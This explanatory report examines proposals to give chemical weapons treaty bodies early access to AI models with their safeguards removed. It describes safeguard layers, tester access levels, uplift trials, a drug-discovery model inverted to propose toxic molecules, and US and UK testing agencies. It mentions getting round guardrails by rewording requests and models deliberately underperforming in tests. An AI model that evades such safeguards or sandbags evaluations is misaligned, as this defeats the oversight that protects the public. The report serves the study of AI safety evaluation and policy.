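# Early access to unrestricted AI models for regulators and weapons treaty bodies

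## What is being proposed, and what is an unrestricted model?

Early access to unrestricted AI models means that a developer lets an outside body test a frontier model before public release, with some or all of the model's safeguards reduced or removed. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and safeguards are the measures that stop it from giving harmful help. Safeguards hinder testing because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. National testing units in the United States and Britain already receive models on such terms. A newer proposal would extend the practice to treaty bodies, the international organisations that implement treaties on behalf of their member states. The main candidate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC).

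The clearest published version of the proposal is in *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion article by Ash Jogalekar (2025) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He wants the chemical weapons bodies to work with the companies that build the latest models and "perhaps get early access to unrestricted versions", to find out how capable the models are at designing molecules. He writes little more about the idea and does not specify which safeguards would be removed, who would use the models or what would happen to the results.

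Jogalekar argues that the lists of controlled chemicals change slowly, by international consensus and often after somebody has been harmed. By his count, 27 months passed between the first use of a Novichok nerve agent and its entry on the treaty's list. Design software changes much faster. Drug and agrochemical companies routinely use it to find useful molecules, and it would need little modification to find harmful ones. Many of these programs still require a licence and specialist skill, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots, increasingly let people run such tools with requests in ordinary language. Those models have guardrails, but Jogalekar thinks users can often get round them by patiently rewording their requests. He therefore wants the OPCW to expand its own research and to have scientists inside and outside the organisation try out the tools. He thinks AI makes the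 production and use of nerve agents more likely by a small but consequential margin.

### The treaty and its lists

The CWC has been in force since 1997. Clapham and Hotchkiss, who are science policy staff at the OPCW, report in *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change* (2025) that the treaty has 193 members, called States Parties, and that only four countries are outside it. They write that the verified destruction of the last declared stockpile was completed in July 2023, after 26 years of work. With the declared stockpiles gone, the OPCW gives more of its attention to keeping new weapons from appearing.

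Whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends on its purpose. Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them) are chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a purpose the treaty permits and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. A factory can lawfully keep a tank of a toxic industrial chemical it needs, but the same chemical in an artillery shell is a weapon. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a chemical intended for weapons purposes, including a new one, is banned whether or not any list names it. According to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, an explainer on a disarmament website, the criterion exists so that the treaty covers chemicals nobody has developed yet.

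The treaty's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, identify the chemicals to which declarations and inspections apply. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Schedule 1 covers high-risk chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers those that industry may make in bulk. Inspectors can also visit some plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, as *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, notes.

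A newly designed agent is therefore illegal from the moment somebody makes it as a weapon. But until states list it, it is not covered by much of the system for detecting such agents, namely the declarations, routine inspections and trade restrictions for scheduled chemicals. Jogalekar's complaint about static lists is sound if it is about detection, but would be wrong if it meant that novel agents are legal.

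Diplomacy and procedure also explain more of the delay in his example than any lack of chemical knowledge does. Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, reports that the Soviet Union developed the Novichok agents before the treaty entered into force, so their existence was already known in 2018. Russia first objected to the proposal to list them, then agreed after other states accepted its own proposal to add further chemicals. States agreed on the change, the first in the history of the annex, in November 2019. It took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the UK government, so about six of the 27 months passed after the decision. A model that predicted the next agent could give states an earlier warning, but they would still have to agree on how to respond.

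In principle they could act on a prediction, before anyone has used the substance. One criterion for Schedule 1 is past development or use as a weapon, but another is a structure closely related to that of a listed chemical, where the new one "can be expected to have" comparable properties.

Article VII of the treaty requires each member state to pass laws that forbid people and companies to do what the treaty prohibits, and to name a National Authority as its point of contact, according to the OPCW's guidance on national implementation. Britain's National Authority is the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, which draws its powers from the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Each year Britain declares its relevant plant sites, and inspectors from the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's staff, visit some of them to check the declarations. The members decide policy, and their yearly Conference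 of the States Parties is the OPCW's principal organ, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. A Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, reviews new science for the Secretariat and the members.

### What the safeguards are

"Unrestricted" has no fixed meaning, because developers stack several safeguards on top of one another and can remove each separately.

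Refusal training is the most deeply embedded restriction. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further to decline harmful requests. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the developer can't simply switch it off. To provide a model without it, the developer has to keep or make another version.

Filters are separate programs around the model. One checks the user's request before it reaches the model, and another checks the answer before it reaches the user. Some developers also monitor the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working towards an answer. A developer can disable filters for a single tester and leave them running for everyone else. Account controls form another layer outside the filters and include identity checks, limits on the number of requests, and the suspension of users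 suspected of misuse.

Developers also sometimes leave whole topics out of the training data, and removing refusals and filters does not restore what the model never learned. A model without any safeguards may then do badly on a chemistry test for a reason unrelated to its general ability, which can mislead a tester who overlooks the omission. Someone could later teach the model the missing material through further training. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes a list of excluded topics in the minimum information that a developer should give an outside tester.

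### Five degrees of access

Charnock and colleagues surveyed published test reports and research and sorted access into three levels by depth. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal numbers and permission to retrain it, and white-box access shows the internals in full. For a treaty body, it helps to divide the levels slightly differently, by what the developer hands over at each step.

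The public product offers the lowest level of access. It shows what the safeguards let through, which is a fair guide to casual misuse, and it exposes nothing that a paying customer could not obtain. But it is a poor way to measure what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards can hide the upper limit of the model's abilities, and that limits on the number of requests may leave the tester with too few runs for a statistically meaningful result. Findings about a product already on sale also come too late to affect the decision to release it.

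Switching off the filters lets the tester see everything the model produces. Running the same requests with the filters on and then off measures how much protection they give. The model still has its refusal training, so if it doesn't produce what was asked for, it may have refused or may have been unable to do it. Its chain of thought can help the tester tell which. This arrangement mostly exposes information about the defences. For example, a record of which requests a filter missed would be useful to an attacker.

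The next step is a version without refusal training, which developers call "helpful-only". It answers nearly everything as well as it can. This is usually what people mean by an unrestricted model, and testing it is the most direct way to measure how much help the model could provide if every safeguard failed. However, Charnock and colleagues concede that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to assist a cyberattack, and the same reasoning applies to chemistry. The measurement is also limited, because testers can try only a small fraction of possible requests and the result depends on how skilfully they ask.

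Permission to fine-tune the model lets testers continue its training on examples they choose. This can bring out abilities that no wording of a request would reveal, and it approximates what a determined and well-equipped user could achieve with a model that is open to modification. The examples, and any tricks for getting past the safeguards, are hazardous material that someone has to store. If the fine-tuning takes place on the developer's computers, a chemical weapons agency would be sending its specialist data to a private company. Testers with this level of access often also see the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. These make measurements more precise, but a clever tester can also use them to work out commercial secrets such as the model's size.

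The highest level of access is to the model's weights. Testers who can see all of the model's internals can look directly for dangerous abilities and for signs that it is deliberately underperforming in a test. Much of this can be done through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers. But anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run and retrain the model without the developer, filters and account controls no longer apply, and nobody can recall the copy. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried even white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the company keeps private.

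Removing safeguards and opening up the internals are thus separate choices. Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access, and the lowest already includes helpful-only versions and the ability to turn filters off. They consider this level the minimum under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers that sign the Code are asked to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define the term, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that it can be interpreted differently. On their interpretation, Jogalekar's request is technically modest and is unusual mainly because of who would receive the model.

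Early access also raises problems of timing. The same Code treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, yet the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the private evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Testers with so little time tend to find only the obvious problems. During a longer testing period, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the released version may differ from the one tested.

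### Measuring a model and anticipating threats

Jogalekar's sentence covers two kinds of work, measuring how dangerous the model is and using it to research what new chemical threats might appear. These need different things from a developer.

Measurement produces a judgement about the model. Testers usually measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. They can choose tasks whose answers they already know, or harmless tasks of similar difficulty, then report a score and keep the transcripts confidential. The developer needs the result before deciding whether to release the model, so the testing has to happen early, and it has to be repeated for each new model. A few weeks of access to a helpful-only version, through an interface the developer controls, would be enough for much of this work.

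Threat anticipation produces statements about chemistry. Clapham and Hotchkiss describe how the Scientific Advisory Board already does this by ordinary means, and how its knowledge of novel chemicals and production methods supports detection equipment and medical countermeasures. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by one of the Board's working groups, mentions that AI tools might help foresee threats that the schedules do not capture. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, Britain noted that AI may alter proliferation risks and urged the OPCW to anticipate such changes instead of reacting to them.

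This work could be done with a released model that has its safeguards off, so it doesn't require access before the public. For some questions, the specialised design software that industry already uses would be enough. The work does require lasting access, and probably retraining on expert data, which puts it higher up the ladder than most measurement. Its results are also more dangerous, because a list of plausible new agents is an information hazard, meaning true information that could enable harm if it spread. Jogalekar suggests adding molecules to the official schedules when software has flagged them as similar in effect to known agents. The schedules are public, so the new entries would help inspectors but also anyone looking for a weapon that inspectors did not yet know how to detect.

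The proposal presents early access and molecular design as a single request, but each needs its own argument, because early access is meant for measurement and molecular design for anticipation.

### Evaluators and regulators

Jogalekar calls the chemical weapons bodies regulatory organisations, which blurs the difference between regulators and evaluators. That difference matters once AI companies are involved. A regulator can require, forbid or penalise, while an evaluator tests a model and reports the results, whether or not it has any power over the developer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, is an evaluator. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by its parent institute, NIST, describes developers handing over models with reduced or removed safeguards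 under agreements that support "voluntary product improvements".

Chemical regulators are national. A company that breaks the rules answers to its own government under the laws that Article VII obliges each state to pass, and the OPCW checks on the state. OPCW staff have talked to AI companies before. AiXist (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with AI risks, records an OPCW expert meeting in April 2024 with IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture on verification, analysis and assistance. Such consultation involves no testing and gives the OPCW no power over a product.

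If the OPCW received an unrestricted model now, it would act as an evaluator. It could tell the developer or its own member states that the model gave worrying help with chemical weapons, but only the developer, or a government with the legal power to insist, could hold back the release.

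## What could a chemical weapons agency learn from an unrestricted model?

Refusals can give a capable model the same test score as a weak one. In a hypothetical example, testers give two models the same 100 chemistry tasks. The first model could solve 60 of them but refuses 90, easy and hard alike, so it answers ten, gets six right and scores 6%. The second model never refuses but can solve only six tasks, so it also scores 6%. If the developers remove the refusals, the first model scores 60% and the second still scores 6%.

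The hidden ability matters because refusals can fail. If someone finds a way of wording requests that cuts the first model's refusal rate from 90% to 45%, the model will answer 55 tasks and solve 33 of them. The same wording won't change the second model's results, because that model wasn't refusing any tasks.

A careful tester would notice the 90 refusals and could calculate that the first model succeeded on 60% of the tasks it answered. That figure is correct in this example, but in a real test it would be a fair estimate only if the refused tasks resembled the answered ones. Safeguards are meant to refuse the most dangerous tasks, so the model would mostly answer milder ones. Ten answers are also a small sample. And a model may give a vague reply instead of a plain refusal, which a grader would mark as wrong.

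### A drug-discovery model in reverse

The best-known evidence on AI and the design of toxic molecules comes from a specialist program that had no built-in refusals. Switzerland started the Spiez CONVERGENCE conference series in 2014 to follow how advances in chemistry and biology affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. For the 2021 meeting, the organiser, a Swiss federal laboratory for protection against such weapons, invited an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to explain how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's scientists later wrote that they had never considered this before.

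Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described what the team did next in a 2022 paper in Nature Machine Intelligence. The company had a program that proposes new molecules and scores them. Normally the score goes up if the software predicts a useful biological effect and down if it predicts toxicity. The team changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity also raised the score. In less than six hours on the company's own server, the program proposed 40,000 molecules that scored within the range the team had set. The team compared them with public databases and found that some were known chemical warfare agents. Many others were new, and the software predicted that they would be more toxic than the publicly known agents.

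King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) points out that nobody made any of the molecules. Nobody therefore knows how many of the new ones are as poisonous as predicted, how many a chemist could make, or how many would be stable enough to store. The 40,000 are predictions that passed a threshold, and such predictions tend to be least reliable for molecules unlike those the software was trained on. The known agents that reappeared are stronger evidence, because they show that the search reached a region of chemistry where real weapons are found.

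Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre" and added that the world already has enough such agents. This is a fair point about an attacker who only wants a working weapon, since a known agent is a safer choice than an untested prediction. It applies less to an attacker who wants a substance that is not on the treaty's schedules and that detectors may not recognise.

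Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the company briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on the study. Ekins also lists an invitation to a workshop that the OPCW and the international chemists' union held in The Hague in June 2022. The OPCW could therefore hear about the finding directly from the researchers within months, without access to the software. The published paper left out details of the method. The Swiss laboratory reviewed the text before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more, but Ekins still asks in his slides whether the team should have published it at all.

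### From a design to a weapon

The 2022 study needed people who could run and modify a specialist program, but general-purpose models can now do part of that work. The OPCW's 2026 report on AI describes "agentic" systems, which pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. They can coordinate the design, evaluation and improvement of a molecule and try several strategies in parallel. Other AI tools propose ways of making a molecule or predict whether a reaction will work, and a general-purpose model can pass results from one tool to the next in place of a human operator.

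Cloud laboratories carry out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. In self-driving laboratories, software also chooses the next experiment. A RAND study cited in the report identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. Someone who combined design software with a remote laboratory could in principle have a complex molecule designed and made without handling any chemicals. Authorities that look for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment would then see only part of the activity. For now, automated laboratories are most common in advanced research, and according to one review discussed in the report, the security concerns are manageable if operators take precautions.

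Someone with a molecular design still has to make the chemical. According to the OPCW, illicit production of highly toxic chemicals has historically been held back by the need for know-how that chemists build up through experience, and by the difficulty of obtaining starting materials, specialised equipment and reliable suppliers. The report finds that AI planning tools can lower the technical barriers to working out how to make a chemical and shorten the time this takes. A plan doesn't supply materials or a safe workplace, though, and anyone who succeeds in making an agent must still store, transport and spread it.

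An agency would learn most from separate results for each stage. One model might propose plausible new molecules but be no help with laboratory work, while another might be poor at invention but good at helping a beginner with a weapon that chemists have understood for decades. A single score for "chemistry" would hide this difference. The first model would concern the people who maintain detection equipment and the schedules of controlled chemicals, while the second would mostly concern the police, chemical suppliers and the developer's own safeguards team.

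### What developers have reported

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a similar distinction in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the dangers it tests for. *CB Threat Models*, an April 2026 online summary of the policy, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-1 concerns existing weapons, while CB-2 concerns new ones. In version 3.3 of the policy, a model reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas. The previous wording referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic calls the change a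 clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) applies these thresholds to a model the company released on 1 September in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Both have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model has CB-1 capabilities and could meaningfully help somebody with basic training make a known weapon. It concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of CB-2, because it can't replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, again with uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model from June, gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

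These judgements rank the risks differently from Jogalekar's proposal. He worries most about software that designs new agents, which is closer to CB-2. The threshold that Anthropic says its model has already crossed concerns less skilled people and known agents. The treaty's schedules already cover many of those agents, so a list of newly predicted molecules would do little to reduce that risk.

The evidence behind the judgements is thin, particularly for chemistry. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2, but finds that this conclusion rests mostly on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also question an automated biology test because they estimate that the human participants had two to ten times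 the model's resources. With fewer resources, a model can score badly even with every refusal removed. The reviewers found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to assess chemical or biological risk before release, as it did for other risks.

A chemical weapons agency could help with the shortage of experts by providing graders. The OPCW describes its core expertise as chemistry and its application to chemical weapons, including their properties and detection. Few organisations outside national defence laboratories have people with this expertise, and even a handful of extra graders would make a noticeable difference to a panel of three.

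In a more detailed study from Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unnamed pre-release model in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) fields. They recruited 527 people with limited training. The chemistry participants had passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had not finished a chemistry degree. Everyone wrote a plan for an invented attack. In each field, one group had only the internet, and another had the model from the start. A third group worked without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which involved the model.

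The researchers counted a result as "material uplift" only if, on at least one measure, the model improved both the plans people wrote from scratch and those they revised. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale.

| Field | Plans written with the model | Instructions rated expert level or better | Material uplift confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No |
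| Biological | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |

The model gave expert-level instruction more often in chemistry than in any other field, yet people who used it wrote chemical plans that were no better scientifically than those of people with a search engine. The search engine may have already supplied enough information, or beginners may have been unable to use what the model told them. Operational parts of the plans, such as avoiding detection, improved somewhat when people revised earlier work, but not enough to meet the rule. Testing only the quality of a model's answers can therefore exaggerate the danger, which gives an agency reason to ask for trials with people as well as a version without refusals.

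The model may still have helped with chemistry, because a rule that requires improvement in both comparisons will miss some real effects. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores reflect what experts thought would happen. The study also doesn't contradict Anthropic, which tested a different model and relied largely on expert judgement to reach its verdict. Gupta and colleagues note that such reports are generally hard to compare, and cite earlier research in which no developer's report met a proposed standard for describing chemical and biological tests.

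### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

Critics often complain that developers measure biological risk and assume the result holds for chemistry. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, an essay in a newsletter on chemical threats and open-source intelligence, explains that developers started with biology because an engineered disease can spread by itself and could kill far more people than a chemical release. OpenAI's safety framework puts biological and chemical risks in one category and, according to the essay, uses biological tests to judge when a model has reached a dangerous level. But chemical weapons need different materials, production methods and suppliers, so a model's chemical ability could rise without the biological tests detecting it.

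There is good evidence that developers test for biological risk more than chemical risk. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial with human participants for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some of them with a version of Claude without safeguards. The CBRN section of Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) has headings only for biological risk. For the September 2026 card, people tested the model for both chemical and biological risk, but the automated tests listed in the CBRN section are still all biological.

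Biological results can be a misleading proxy for chemical ones. In the Amazon study, the model gave expert-level instruction 19% of the time in biology and 69% of the time in chemistry. The proxy would have been accurate for material uplift, however, which the study did not confirm in either field. Gupta and colleagues conclude that testers must evaluate each field independently.

Developers' announcements are also hard for a chemical weapons agency to use when they combine chemical and biological risks in one category. The summary of CB-1 refers to "chemical and/or biological weapons", so a model could cross the threshold through biology alone. This can err on the side of caution, because a model that is dangerous in biology also counts as dangerous in chemistry. The opposite error, understating chemical danger, is more worrying, and could happen if a model's chemical capabilities advance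 while its biological capabilities stay below the threshold. An agency with direct access could ask for the chemical results separately or produce them itself.

The complaint is sometimes overstated. *Mind the Chemical Gap* lists several sets of chemical test questions, one with more than 30,000 prompts. It also presents the OPCW's 2026 report as the first acknowledgement of the problem at treaty level, but the commentary it cites for this is dated November 2025, four months before the report appeared. The essay is more convincing on what the existing tests measure. They test whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, can reason about it or refuses to discuss it, but none tests whether a model can help an analyst find a hidden weapons programme.

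For a treaty body, that second ability may be the more useful one. The essay proposes giving models realistic fragments of public information, such as customs records, satellite images and purchasing documents, and scoring how well they distinguish real cases from innocent ones. Testers would count false alarms and check whether the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. The answers would come from cases that are already public, and the test would contain no recipes. Testers would need an unrestricted model only where the public version's filters blocked legitimate analysis. The essay expresses low to moderate confidence that such a test would improve detection.

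### Do open tools make the access unnecessary?

Much of the software that worries arms control specialists is available without anyone's permission. Ekins's slides describe the program in the 2022 study as similar to open-source software that anyone could obtain. The OPCW lists open-source tools that people can install on their own computers and commercial services with little or no identity checking. Users can also remove the refusals from open-weight general-purpose models, whose developers publish the weights. The OPCW can use any of these, as can a malicious chemist. On this view, the agency would learn little from early access to a closed model about threats that already exist outside the developer's control.

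For molecular design, the objection is largely right. The OPCW's advisers recommend that the Secretariat use AI tools to map the chemicals around known agents, and it could start with existing software. Running the tools itself would also keep its questions inside the organisation. A frontier model might make the work faster, but it wouldn't make a specialist program's toxicity predictions more accurate.

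The objection is weaker when the aim is to measure what a general-purpose model adds. One reply is that if open models later reach the level of today's best closed ones, testing a closed model gives an agency a preview of what anybody will be able to run. The warning time depends on the gap between the two. A gap of a few weeks would leave almost no time to prepare. Nine months would be too short to change the schedules at the pace of the Novichok decision, but it could be enough to warn national authorities or adjust detection work.

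This argument supports access to closed models without refusals more than it supports access before release. If the gap is nine months, an agency that tests a model the day after release still has nearly all of it. Early testing matters more for changing the product. Amazon, for example, found material uplift in the radiological field and changed the model's training and filters before wider release. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

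The other reply is that a frontier model can join many steps together. Separate open tools can propose molecules, plan how to make them and predict their properties, but each requires a user who knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer. A general-purpose model could take over some of that judgement. Testing the tools one at a time would not reveal the danger, because it would come from combining them. The OPCW's report treats the trend towards such combined systems as important, but only as a general development in research, and doesn't measure how much they help with weapons chemistry.

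An agency could measure how much an unrestricted closed model adds to open tools by adding one group to the usual trial. Some participants would have only the internet, some would also have open models and open chemistry software, and some would have all of that plus the closed model. Using harmless tasks would make the results less dangerous to store. Suppose the three groups succeed on 20%, 35% and 40% of the tasks. Comparing the last group only with the first would attribute a gain of 20 percentage points to the closed model, even though open tools alone provide 15 of them. If the last group instead reached 70%, the closed model would add 35 points beyond the open tools, and the objection that it adds little would fail. Amazon's study compared its model with a search engine and had no group with open chemistry software, so its results can't distinguish between these two cases.

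## Which government agencies already test models without safeguards?

CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain test frontier models before release, and developers often remove safeguards for them. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could help with nuclear weapons. All three agencies need the developers' consent, but since August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to demand access to a general-purpose model and to fine a company that refuses.

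### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up under President Biden in 2023. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the unit's name in June 2025 but kept its voluntary agreements and testing work, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

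In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of participating developers to five. NIST said CAISI had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Developers take part voluntarily. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the companies nor other parts of the federal government are legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

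By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. It is unclear how many were of models without safeguards, and it could be only a few. The agreements cover tests after release as well as before it, and NIST doesn't break the total down by date, subject or type of access.

NIST writes that developers "frequently" supply models with "reduced or removed safeguards". This could mean switching off the filters or providing a helpful-only version. The word "frequently" implies that CAISI tests some models with their safeguards in place.

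The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where government specialists can compare a model's answers to weapons questions with secret information. Testers who have only public sources may be able to tell that an answer is plausible but not whether it is correct. However, people without a security clearance, who may include the engineers responsible for the safeguards, can't see the full results.

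CAISI draws on other departments for much of its weapons expertise. Evaluators from across the government can join its tests, and they give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. When the taskforce started in November 2024, its members came from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. Its subjects included chemical and biological security.

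CAISI's own work also officially includes chemistry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named chemical weapons, along with cybersecurity and biosecurity, among the risks the renamed unit would focus on, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). There is little public evidence of what it has done about chemical weapons. The American and British institutes' joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November 2024, had sections on biology, cyber capabilities, software development and safeguards, but none on chemistry.

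### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that created another route to early access, only for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, with the help of a classified testing process. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners".

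O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, describes this as up to 30 days before public release, but the 30 days are counted back from the release to selected companies, which often comes before the public one. If those companies receive a model three weeks ahead of the public, the government could have it more than seven weeks ahead.

An earlier draft of the order provided for 90 days, and many AI companies wanted less (Gold, 2026, *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*). Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, close to the 20 that the European Code of Practice treats as adequate for most evaluations. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could take part and offer much less.

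Section 3 doesn't mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it doesn't specify whether developers should remove any safeguards. It wouldn't cover a model that was dangerous in chemistry but unremarkable at hacking, although CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements. The order also rules out using the section to require a licence or approval for new models.

The administration completed the detailed testing framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Outsiders can't tell from his comments what the reviewers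 looked for or which safeguards were on.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Soon after the order, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the halt would last while the administration implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models internally and work with other agencies. Officials also had it take down the announcement of its May agreements.

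The order had already put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of the new process and given the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST. Some officials complained to the newspaper that the order had assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

CAISI had not resumed publication by 8 November, three months after the administration finished the framework, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By then the unit had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It had no permanent director, because the White House had removed one in April and his replacement had resigned. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that the administration was planning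 to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House. The unit still has a role in the new framework, according to the same article.

The halt removes the easiest way for a treaty body to learn from these tests. The OPCW can read a public report, but would need the American government's agreement to see a confidential one. Even before June, the public reports were an incomplete guide, because CAISI could choose which findings to release. In one published assessment, CAISI judged a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to be weaker in accuracy, security and cost efficiency.

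A bill in Congress would make American testing compulsory and extend it to chemical weapons. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to models before their first release and after substantial changes. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to check models for serious cyber capabilities and the ability to help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Two committees have yet to consider the bill.

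The administration has asked companies to arrange more checks themselves. At a meeting on 3 December, signatories of a voluntary accord on AI safety agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These auditors would monitor model safety for the companies, which is different from giving a government agency a model to test.

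### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, also without legal power over developers. In evidence to Parliament on 8 July 2026, a minister said the institute already receives recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. He said legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but Britain had not announced any mandatory testing by August, when eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported his evidence.

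Voluntary access has sometimes been very good, but it is selective. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

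OpenAI has published the most detailed description of the safeguards removed for UK AISI. In September 2025 it reported that the institute had tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, using helpful-only models and unreleased versions of the safeguards. OpenAI could also switch off individual protections, and it let testers read the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations for danger. This allowed testers to find out which layer had stopped an attack and try the next layer separately. The access went further than a helpful-only model alone, but the testing concerned biology.

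The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the misuse of chemical and biological capabilities among its priorities in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It has written two private question sets, Chemistry QA and Biology QA, which cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with biology doctorates average 40–50% on Biology QA, and a model first outscored them in 2024. AISI now describes frontier models as far beyond PhD level in both subjects.

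These scores don't directly measure how much a model would help someone make chemical weapons. A high score in general chemistry shows that a model knows the subject, which is useful to students as well as weapons makers. The question sets are private so that developers can't train their models on the answers, but this also prevents outsiders from judging how closely the questions resemble the tasks a weapons maker would face.

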